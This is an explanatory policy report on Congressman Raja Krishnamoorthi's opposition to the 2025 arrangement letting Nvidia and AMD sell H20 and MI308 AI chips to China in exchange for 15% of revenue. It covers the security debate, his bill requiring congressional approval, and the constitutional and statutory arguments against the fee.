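# Raja Krishnamoorthi's opposition to the 15% Nvidia–AMD China chip deal

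## The 15% arrangement and Krishnamoorthi's position in Congress

In August 2025, President Donald Trump's administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, sell certain artificial intelligence chips to China if they paid the US government 15% of the revenue. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was then the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. He attacked the arrangement as a misuse of export controls on the day Trump confirmed it, and later argued that it was unlawful. He backed two bills in response, one to require congressional approval for such exports and one to ban the fees and refund them.

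### Export licences and the limits on AI chips

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled products and another of foreign companies that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Under its own guidance, BIS can approve or refuse some sales case by case, and it used that discretion in August 2025 to approve the Nvidia and AMD chips.

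In October 2022, the United States barred exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes several aims behind the controls, including keeping the American lead in advanced chips, slowing China's progress, and addressing concerns about Beijing's policy of turning commercial technology to military use. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire supports the controls because he thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and electricity generation, and trails badly only in computing power. A leading AI model takes enormous numbers of chips working together, and by his figures the computing needed to train one has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If he is right, chips are the one input where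 a restriction can do much to slow China's progress in AI.

Nvidia disagreed, arguing that the controls shut American firms out of one of the world's largest markets and could push other countries toward Chinese AI technology. Other critics said the controls would spur China to build its own chips, though the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance in technology.

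### The H20 and the MI308

Before the controls, China brought in 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire, so Nvidia had good reason to look for a chip it could still sell there. The 2022 rules limited a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. To comply, Nvidia made the H800, a degraded version of the H100, its best product at the time, according to Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with a new rule based on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and performance density, which relates that figure to the chip's size.

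Nvidia responded with the H20. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, lists 2,400 as one of the new thresholds for total processing performance, equivalent to 150 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H20 performs 148 trillion, which multiplied by 16 gives a score of 2,368, a little over 1% below the threshold.

The H20 is therefore weak in raw computing speed. The H100 performs 989 trillion of the same operations per second, almost seven times as many, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. But the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can move up to 4.0 terabytes of data per second in and out of it, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. The 2023 rule did not limit this transfer rate, known as memory bandwidth.

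How much that matters depends on what the buyer does with the chip. The H20 is poor at training a model, or building it from data, which takes both fast computation and high bandwidth. Running a finished model, called inference, often depends more on bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's stored parameters repeatedly as it writes an answer. If a 70-gigabyte model has to be read in full for each fragment of text, each reading takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and about 21 on an H100 at peak bandwidth. Real systems serve many users at once, which complicates the arithmetic, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also put one of Nvidia's new China chips more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models.

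The gap between the two uses had also narrowed by 2025. *The H20 Problem*, a paper by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that developers now run models to improve them. They use existing models to generate training data, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which takes more inference. A chip that is good only at inference is therefore also somewhat useful for development. The institute was urging the government to stop H20 sales, but this part of its argument depends on how AI laboratories work, not on its view of China.

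AMD similarly created the MI308 by cutting down its MI300 to meet the American thresholds. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times considered the MI308 unsuitable for training large language models and expected buyers to use it for inference. According to AMD, the full-strength MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second, but those figures can't be assumed to apply to the MI308.

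### From the April halt to the August deal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China (Nvidia, 2025). Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

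That concern had a basis in existing rules, which already forbade sending such chips to China for use in a supercomputer. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would meet that threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, roughly 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. To stay within the rules, they would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 separate clusters, which no company would do unless the law forced it to. The conclusion that the chips would go into supercomputers is inferred from the size of the orders, and the institute's evidence that Tencent had already built such a cluster is circumstantial. Still, the size of the orders makes the April decision look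 like a reasonable reading of the rules.

AMD told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025), dated 15 April, that the new requirement also applied to its MI308 and could lead to charges of up to about $800 million. Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7% in late trading, as Fortune (2025) reported. The final charge was $4.5 billion, for inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer had buyers for. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

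Either company could apply for a licence, so the requirement was not formally a ban, but in practice sales stopped. In July the administration changed course, and both companies disclosed that Washington would let them resume sales. AMD's application would be "moving forward for review", according to a company statement in PC Gamer's *It's not just Nvidia that's looking to cash in*.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave two explanations for the reversal, neither of which involved a payment to the Treasury. Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* recounts his argument that selling these chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick also told CNBC that the renewed sales were linked to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets.

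According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed on the 15% revenue share on 6 August, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. The *Financial Times* reported the licences on 8 August and the revenue share, for both Nvidia and AMD, on 10 August.

Trump confirmed the arrangement at a press conference on 11 August. He said he had first told Huang, "I want 20 percent if I'm going to approve this for you", and Huang had talked him down to 15%. "So we negotiated a little deal," Trump said, as reported in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), an Associated Press story. He also called the H20 "obsolete", which was fair for training, since a newer generation had by then succeeded even the H100, but much too dismissive for running models.

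Trump described haggling over the percentage and presented it as a condition of his approval, rather than as a charge for processing a licence. This became important once critics turned to the constitutional ban on export taxes and the statute that bars fees for export licences.

### What the government left unpublished

Trump had announced the 15% figure but few other details. Nvidia would not discuss them and said only that it follows government rules. The Tax Policy Center asked how the administration would structure the payment and what would stop a company from avoiding it, for instance by selling to a middleman in another country who then resold the chips to China. It found no answers in what the administration had released.

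More than two weeks later, on 27 August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, discussed the arrangement during the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025; Nvidia's fiscal year runs ahead of the calendar year). She told analysts that officials had expressed "an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had still not published a regulation to that effect. Some Chinese customers had their licences by then, but Nvidia had not shipped them anything.

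Her wording suggests that the terms were loose. An expectation is weaker than an obligation, and it leaves open what would happen if a company shipped its chips and then declined to pay. In a filing after the call, Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could expose it to litigation, according to Fortune (2025). Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. On 19 September, the Congressional Research Service was still qualifying its legal comments with the phrase "depending on the facts as they continue to emerge".

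Kress thought Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political obstacles cleared. Fifteen percent of that is $300 million to $750 million. The Tax Policy Center cites one Wall Street firm's estimate of about $2 billion in total new revenue. Although very small relative to the federal budget, this is a lot of money to collect from two companies without a published rule.

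### Krishnamoorthi's post

The House set up a select committee in January 2023, usually called the select committee on China, to study U.S. rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party. Krishnamoorthi was its ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party, from the start. Republicans held the House in 2025, so its chair was Republican John Moolenaar of Michigan.

The post gave Krishnamoorthi a staff, a prominent speaking slot at hearings and a title that made reporters likely to call him. He could issue statements on behalf of the committee's Democrats and write to officials and companies with questions. Like any member of the House, he could also introduce bills and seek co-sponsors. When Trump confirmed the deal on 11 August, Krishnamoorthi issued such a statement, calling the deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls" and promising to seek answers about its legal basis.

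Krishnamoorthi could not compel those answers. The chair decides when a committee holds hearings and on what subject. House rules let the minority call witnesses, but only at a hearing the chair has already scheduled. A subpoena, which legally obliges a person to testify or hand over documents, requires approval from the chair or a majority of the committee. An official who ignored a letter from Krishnamoorthi alone risked only some bad publicity.

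Passing legislation was even harder. The select committee investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the full House. Bills on export controls normally go to the Foreign Affairs Committee, where a Republican chair decides whether to take them up, and the Republican leadership then controls which bills reach a vote. A discharge petition can bypass the leadership, but it needs 218 signatures when the House is at full strength, and Democrats could not reach that number without Republican help.

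Such help was plausible on chip controls, because Krishnamoorthi had worked on them with the committee's Republicans before. On 30 January 2025 he and Moolenaar wrote to Mike Waltz, then Trump's national security adviser, about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a strong AI model. Their letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published with *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), asked the administration to consider restricting exports of the H20 and similar chips, and to pay more attention to chips made for inference. It also asked for stricter checks on shipments through third countries. They wrote that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarterly statement, though most of those shipments went to users elsewhere.

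The letter predates the 15% arrangement by more than six months, and the committee's Republican chair also signed it. It asked for limits on the H20 when nobody was proposing to charge for exporting it, so Krishnamoorthi's opposition in August is hard to attribute to party politics alone.

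## The security objection and the bill to require approval by Congress

On 27 July 2025, two weeks before the 15% arrangement became public, Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick about the decision to let H20 sales resume. Nobody had yet publicly mentioned a payment. The two accused the administration of misusing chip controls by trading the restriction away in talks with Beijing.

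### The July letter

In a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Krishnamoorthi and Meeks began by saying that Congress wrote export control law to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and to advance American foreign policy. They quoted Lutnick as saying that the administration had "put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets", and Bessent as calling the H20 controls "a negotiating chip" in trade talks in Geneva and London. They argued that if Washington bargains with its controls, other governments will assume that every control is negotiable, and allies will doubt its sincerity when it asks them to impose their own.

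They also accused the administration of misleading Congress. On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had testified under oath to the Foreign Affairs Committee. When Meeks asked whether he had approved any controls to gain leverage in trade negotiations, Kessler denied it and said that controls rest on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests". Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote that the remarks by Lutnick and Bessent contradicted him.

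The contradiction is weaker than they made it sound. Kessler was explaining why the government imposes controls, while Lutnick was explaining why it had lifted one. BIS could have restricted the H20 in April for security reasons, and the White House could have given up the restriction in July in exchange for magnets. But this defense of Kessler implies that the administration traded away a protection it believed in. Bessent offered another explanation, that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, but then it is hard to see why BIS restricted the H20 in April.

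The letter also cited a *New York Times* report that Trump had decided to lift the restriction by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks inferred that Trump had not consulted the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. They said they no longer trusted the administration to follow the review process in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law behind most of these controls.

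### The August statement

Krishnamoorthi made a similar argument when Trump confirmed the 15% arrangement on 11 August. He said export controls must rest on "genuine security considerations, not creative taxation schemes disguised as national security policy", according to the Associated Press story in Fortune. He also said, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either", expanding on the closing statement of the July letter that export controls are not bargaining chips.

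He also said he would demand full transparency from the administration. Neither the original release of this statement nor a follow-up letter from him has been found. On 11 September, fellow House Democrats Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025) wrote to the administration, asking it to reverse the arrangement, which they compared to "a mafia-style shake-down", and to brief Congress.

### Whether a payment can make a sale safer

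Other critics spelled out the reasoning behind the short statement. Oelofse (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*, quotes Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that the United States shouldn't sell H20s to China if doing so is a security risk, and has no reason to penalize the sale if it isn't. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) likewise calls the choice "either all-in or all-out".

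Gertz's objection holds against this deal, though it is too strong as a general rule. A chip can be somewhat risky, and governments often tax things they want less of without banning them. A charge could discourage sales or pay for something that offsets the harm, but the 15% arrangement was poorly suited to either purpose. Trump and Huang arrived at the rate by haggling, and the administration had not decided how to use the money, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Trump considers allowing Nvidia to sell AI chips in China*, a Reuters story. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expected the payment to cut the companies' gross margins on these chips by 5 to 15 percentage points. To the extent that Nvidia and AMD absorb the cost, Chinese buyers pay the same price and get the same number of chips. Unlike a payment to the Treasury, capping quantities or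 inspecting the buyer's data centres would reduce the risk.

Krishnamoorthi also warned against "gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Once licences bring in money, officials have a reason to approve sales they would otherwise refuse. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that risking security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics raised the opposite concern, telling Reuters that the deal created "an incentive to control things, to then extract a payment". A government could do both, restricting harmless products to sell exemptions and approving dangerous ones for the revenue.

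The sums at stake in August were too small to tempt a government that spends trillions of dollars a year. Fifteen percent of the $16 billion in H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered is $2.4 billion. The temptation would grow if the government applied the same terms to better and more expensive chips, or to other industries, as Bessent had suggested.

The deal could damage American credibility even if the H20 is not dangerous. Chatham House judged the H20 and MI308 unlikely to be "gamechangers" for China, but still thought the deal a serious mistake. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Washington had persuaded them, on security grounds, to give up sales and risk angering Beijing. They have less reason to do so if an American company can pay for permission to sell despite the same concern. Chatham House was forecasting this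 effect, and its article names no ally that had loosened its controls in response to the deal.

### How much the H20 matters to China

Trump's main answer was that the H20 was obsolete, "an old chip that China already has", according to NOTUS's *Critics of Trump’s Chip Deal Say It’s Undercutting His Efforts*. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government did not think the sales compromised national security.

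Moolenaar had already objected to this argument in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published. He wrote that people should compare the H20 with what Chinese companies could make in quantity, but were comparing it with better American chips instead. He cited Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American AI companies expected to deploy over 14 million.

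The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, has around 60% of the H100's performance in inference, while the H20 outperforms the H100 by 20%. An H20 is therefore worth about two 910Cs for running models. Trump was right that the H20 was not new to China, which already had roughly 1 million of them, but the pending orders would have added 1.3 million more. That is six and a half times Huawei's estimated output for the year, or about thirteen times after adjusting for speed. These figures are rough and apply only to inference, but they would have to be very wrong for the H20 to be unimportant. They also weaken Bessent's point about Huawei, because an equivalent chip is of limited use if Huawei can't make enough of them.

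What Chinese companies have done with H20s is less clear. Moolenaar wrote that H20s "directly enabled" R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. The Institute for Progress says that DeepSeek relied mostly on a mixture of H20s and older H800s, so it is hard to tell how much the H20 contributed. Moolenaar also pointed to Tencent, which reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. He thought this almost certainly took a cluster large enough to count as a supercomputer under American rules. He put the threshold at about 4,550 H20s, although the institute, which he cited, had put it at 2,700.

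Military use is harder still to establish. Twenty security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, sent Lutnick a letter on 28 July, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They said they "fully expect" China's armed forces to use the H20 and the models it supports for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. They based this on Beijing's policy of adapting commercial technology for military use, and on a State Department statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. Both are good reasons for suspicion, but the letter gives no example of a weapon or military unit that relies on H20s.

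The signatories added that every H20 takes up components and factory capacity that could go into chips for American buyers, who were waiting months for Nvidia's newest products. This argument applies to new production but is much weaker for the H20s Nvidia had already built and could not sell after April.

### The case for selling

An Nvidia spokesperson said the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and would win developers around the world over to American technology, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Nvidia can't really know that the chip won't help a military. Moolenaar made this point about the more powerful H200 in a later letter to Lutnick, arguing that strict licensing was essential if "even the world's most valuable company" could not rule out military use, as MeriTalk reports.

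The second part is a more serious argument. Developers write their software for a particular company's chips, and moving it to another company's is expensive. In August Nvidia warned that America "cannot repeat 5G", the generation of mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier. Lutnick said more bluntly in July that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack".

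China's industry can become dependent on these chips only if its government allows it. On 12 August, a day after Trump confirmed the deal, Semafor's *Beijing warns against buying Nvidia’s H20 chips* (2025) reported that China had urged domestic companies to avoid the H20, claiming it was poor quality and might be a security threat. Chinese officials suspected that the chip contained back doors, or hidden means of access, which Nvidia denied. A government that discourages purchases whenever it has an alternative is unlikely to let its industry become dependent. Even if Chinese developers do become dependent, they can use the chips in the meantime.

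Other supporters of sales thought the controls were counterproductive. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* that overly broad restrictions protect Chinese chipmakers from American competition, giving them a captive home market whose profits help pay for a complete Chinese supply chain. Moolenaar answered that Chinese manufacturers could not make enough chips to replace the H20, so a ban would not shift much demand to them. That was a good answer for 2025, when factory capacity limited Chinese production, but it becomes weaker as that capacity grows.

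The same article points out that smugglers get around the controls. The *Financial Times* had reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Trump tightened the rules. At that rate, smugglers would bring in $4 billion of chips in a year, a quarter of the value of the pending H20 orders. So the controls missed many chips but still blocked more than they let through.

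The White House responded by attacking the critics. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, told NOTUS it was "quite rich" for Democrats to complain when they had been "totally MIA" while Joe Biden's administration let H20s flow to China. The H20 was legal to export under Biden, and the restriction came from Trump. Krishnamoorthi's earlier letter with Moolenaar is only a partial defence, because they sent it ten days after Biden left office, so it does not show that he pressed a Democratic president for limits on the H20. But Biden's leniency does not show that the chips are safe or that the payment is wise.

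Desai addressed the objection more directly when he told Semafor that the administration could both raise "historic revenue" and "safeguard our national security." Doing both is possible in principle, but he did not explain how the administration would keep the revenue from influencing its decisions.

### Who agreed in Congress

Moolenaar, the Republican chair of Krishnamoorthi's committee, had praised the April ban in his July letter and asked Lutnick for a briefing on H20 licences by 8 August, the day the Commerce Department approved them. After the 15% arrangement became public, he said there were "questions about the legal basis" for it, according to Axios. He also said the government should not set a precedent that "incentivizes" it to license technology that would improve China's AI. This is a milder version of Krishnamoorthi's argument about revenue. Semafor's *Republican China hawk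 dings Trump on chips* (2025) reports similar criticism from Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska who was not running for re-election.

Democratic senators Mark Warner, Chuck Schumer, Jack Reed, Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Trump on 15 August. Schumer led the Senate Democrats, and the others held senior posts on committees covering intelligence, the armed forces, foreign relations, defence spending and banking. According to *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, they called the payment "a commission on a sale of AI-enabling technology to our main global competitor" and asked Trump to reverse course. They also cited ECRA's ban on licence fees. Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025) lists their questions, which included who had negotiated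 the deal, who would assess the 15%, where the money would go and whether other companies would get similar terms. They wanted answers by 22 August.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supported the export licences but objected to linking them to revenue, his office told NOTUS. Liccardo said he would rather sell the chips openly than have China get them without any American insight into where they went. Krishnamoorthi objected to both the sale and the payment, but a person can think the H20 is fine to sell and still oppose the payment. Someone who thinks the chip is dangerous would oppose the sale even without the payment.

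### The No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act

Krishnamoorthi's first bill, the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (H.R. 5022), dealt with the sales. He introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 22 August 2025 with two other Democrats, Ami Bera of California and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii.

The bill would require approval from the commerce secretary and then Congress before anyone could export an advanced AI chip to China. The commerce secretary would review the export with the secretaries of defense, energy and state and the director of national intelligence. They would have to consider the effects on security and America's technological lead, the risks of military use and human rights abuses, whether China could get comparable chips in comparable volume elsewhere, and the economic impact on American companies and workers. The commerce secretary could approve the export only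 after finding it in the country's security and foreign policy interests, and would then have 30 days to send Congress a report naming the chip, the buyer and the intended use.

Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution specifically approving the export. A joint resolution has the force of law, so both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. If Congress did nothing, the chips would stay in the United States. "Either Congress says 'yes,' or it doesn't go at all," Krishnamoorthi said. The bill would exempt humanitarian exports, chips for American diplomatic posts in China, and the repair or replacement of chips that reached China lawfully before the act took effect. The act would expire after three years.

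Requiring approval by Congress would make a private bargain like the one between Trump and Huang impossible, and it would strengthen the interagency review that Krishnamoorthi had found inadequate in July. It would also be close to a ban, since Congress struggles to pass even its annual budget bills on time and would have to legislate separately for individual sales. And it would add a political vote to a process that its defenders, including Krishnamoorthi in his July letter, wanted to be based on evidence, because members of Congress can also trade votes on chips for other things.

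*Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval*, from Rep. Ami Bera's office, describes H.R. 5022 as a direct response to Trump's openness to selling China reduced versions of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. On 11 August Trump talked about taking "30% to 50% off" a Blackwell chip. In the days after the deal, Krishnamoorthi's office told NOTUS that he was already finalizing legislation, and cited both the security risk and the legality of the payment. But the bill has no provision on payments, so it would not stop the government from taking 15% of the revenue from an export that Congress approved.

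A reduced Blackwell would clearly need approval, because the bill covers any chip with a total processing performance above 2,400. Even an H100, from the generation before Blackwell, would score about 7,900 at half speed.

Read literally, the bill covers the H20, but only because it joins its processing and density thresholds with "or". The H20 falls just below the bill's limits on processing performance (2,400) and memory bandwidth (4,100 gigabytes per second), and also below its limits on links between chips. But the bill separately covers chips with a performance density of 1.6 or more. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. Under the 2023 export rule, a chip has to reach both 2,400 and 1.6, whereas under the bill either is enough. The bill would therefore also cover many small chips that pose no obvious threat,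 because density measures speed for a given area, not total power. The "or" may be a drafting mistake, but without it the bill would not cover the main chip in the 15% arrangement.

The bill's definition of China covers the country's territory, including Hong Kong and Macau, and anyone who is owned or controlled by the Chinese government or Communist Party or acts on their behalf. It does not clearly cover a private Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, although Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar had warned in January about shipments through third countries.

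According to BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracking service, three more Democrats, André Carson, Josh Gottheimer and Seth Moulton, later joined as cosponsors, but no Republicans did. The Tribune's *US lawmaker urges rolling restrictions on AI chip exports* reports that at the end of August Moolenaar urged Lutnick to allow only chips slightly better than those China could make at scale, a limit that would rise as Chinese technology improved. In principle this is close to Lutnick's stated aim of staying "one step ahead" of what China can build, but they disagreed about the H20, which Moolenaar thought was far more than one step ahead.

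In December, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to give Congress oversight of exports of chips at least as capable as the H20, modelled on its oversight of arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In an arms sale, the administration notifies Congress and can go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution to stop it. Krishnamoorthi's bill would instead require Congress to give its approval first.

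## The legal objection and the bill to ban and refund the fees

Krishnamoorthi's legal criticism hardened over three months. In August 2025 he promised to seek answers about the legal basis for the payment, and his remark about "creative taxation schemes" implied that he saw it as a tax. By November, in a press release for his second bill, he was calling the 15% arrangement "clearly unlawful" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025). He did not specify which law it broke.

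Others questioned whether the deal was legal. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune carried on 11 August, that it had no precedent, "probably because export taxes are unconstitutional". On 11 September, fifteen Democrats from the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, sent Trump a letter asking him to explain the "legal and constitutional basis for taxing the exports of American firms" (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the California Democrat who sponsored the November bill, said the Constitution and existing law "clearly ban" the fee.

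Krishnamoorthi does not appear to have used the phrase "unconstitutional export tax", which is closer to Scissors's wording than to his. But he backed the argument, since the bill he led with Kamlager-Dove quotes the constitutional ban on export taxes.

### The Export Clause

The Constitution's Export Clause (Article I, Section 9, clause 5) provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." It came out of a dispute at the 1787 Constitutional Convention, where Alexander Hamilton and some other delegates wanted the federal government to be able to tax exports, while the southern states, which depended on selling crops such as cotton, fiercely opposed it. This history comes from the work of Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, as told in Lichtenberg (2025), *Trump’s unprecedented, potentially unconstitutional deal with Nvidia and AMD, explained*.

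Most of the court cases concern how far the ban extends beyond the goods themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996) reviews the main ones. In 1901 the Court struck down a stamp tax on export bills of lading, the documents that accompany a shipment, because taxing the document amounted to taxing the cargo. In 1915 it also struck down taxes on chartering ships for export and on insuring export cargo at sea.

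The 1996 case was also about insurance. IBM shipped products to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured them with foreign companies, and the tax authorities billed IBM for a federal tax on the premiums. The government argued that the tax was constitutional because it did not single out exports. The Court disagreed, six to two, holding that even a general tax cannot fall on goods in the course of export.

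The Export Clause does not exempt exporters from every tax. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for a foreign buyer, because the tax applied to all such cheese before any of it was exported. In 1918 it allowed the government to tax the net income of a company in the export business, since that tax fell on profits in general. So Nvidia can't use the clause to avoid corporate income tax on what it earns in China.

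The 15% payment looks much more like the taxes the Court struck down. It comes out of revenue, before costs, and applies only to sales to one foreign country. The closest precedent may be a 1923 case about a tax on sales of baseball equipment. Unlike the 15% payment, that tax applied to domestic sales too, but the Court would not let the government collect it on an export sale, because ownership passed to the buyer just as the goods reached the export carrier. "It sure looks like an export tax to me," Kyle Handley, a professor at the University of California San Diego, said in Reuters' *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks* (2025).

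### Whether the payment could be a user fee

The government may still charge exporters for services it provides them. Congress had exempted tobacco for export from a tax but required a 25-cent stamp on each package to prevent fraud. In 1876, the Court upheld the stamp charge as payment for a service because it was not excessive and did not vary with the package's size or value.

More than a century later, the government relied on that exception to defend a harbor charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that argument for exports in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). The Court held that a user fee on exports must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service. Harbor use depends on things like the ship's size, its time in port and the dredging it needs, rather than the cargo's value. The Court disregarded the charge's label, since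 Congress could otherwise disguise a tax as a fee.

If Nvidia sells $100 million of H20s to a Chinese company under a licence, it owes the government $15 million at the 15% rate. If it sells $200 million, it owes $30 million. BIS reviews the same chip, buyer and intended use in both cases, so its cost of reviewing the licence need not change. A larger order might justify some extra checks, but there is no reason for their cost to rise in proportion to Nvidia's revenue.

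The harbor charge on a $100 million cargo was $125,000, and the money went into a fund for harbors. A 15% payment on the same value would be 120 times as large, and it had no designated use. Trump's account of haggling the rate from 20% to 15% makes a user fee even less plausible, because nothing suggests that the cost of reviewing a licence also fell by a quarter. Jensen told Lichtenberg that he could not see how anyone could classify the payment as a user fee.

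### Chips that ship from Taiwan

The constitutional argument has a weakness that its supporters in Congress did not address. The Export Clause protects goods exported "from any State", but the H20 is made in Taiwan, and chips shipped straight from there to China never pass through an American state. Vivian Dong, a lawyer who wants someone to challenge the payments in court, concedes in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. A judge could rule for the government on this point without deciding whether the 15% is a tax.

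Dong makes another constitutional argument, which applies wherever the chips are shipped from. Only Congress can levy taxes, so the president needs a law that lets him collect one. In a similar case in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a law giving the president emergency economic powers did not authorise tariffs. That case concerned imports, but it suggests that the Court would want clear permission for a charge on chip sales. Congress instead forbade fees in the law that governs export licences.

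### The ban on licence fees

The only sentence on fees in ECRA, the 2018 export control law, is in the U.S. Code's *Licensing* (2023) section. It begins, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of licence applications, and also covers other authorisations and requests under the same rules.

The ECRA ground is the stronger of the two in the bill. ECRA covers shipments between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, so the government can't avoid it by arguing that the H20 is made in Taiwan. The Constitution allows a modest charge that covers the cost of a service, but ECRA bars even that for export licences, so showing that the payment was a genuine user fee wouldn't help either. If the government called the payment a tax to get around ECRA, it would need authority from Congress to collect it.

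The six Democratic senators who wrote to Trump on 15 August seem to have weighed the statutory and constitutional grounds similarly. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) summarised their concern as a possible violation of statutes "and possibly the Constitution".

No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The government could argue that "submission, processing, or consideration" refers only to paperwork. Nvidia would pay nothing to apply and would owe the 15% only on sales made after receiving a licence.

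But "in connection with" is a broad phrase. The Congressional Research Service, writing about the later 25% arrangement, thought it arguably covers a charge imposed under a separate law if the charge relates to an export licence. The 15% payment was more directly connected to export licences, because Trump said he had asked for the money in return for approving the sales. The broad reading also makes more sense of what Congress was doing, since it would be odd to forbid a $500 application fee while letting officials take $15 million from the sale.

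### The case that the deal was lawful

The administration's best defence is that the companies agreed to pay, because a tax is compulsory and a company can give money to the Treasury or promise it in a contract. The Tax Policy Center suspected that, to avoid the constitutional ban, Trump and the companies were implying that the payments were voluntary. It doubted that this would work if the companies could not get licences without paying. The Commerce Department issued the licences two days after Trump and Huang agreed on the payment, which supports that doubt.

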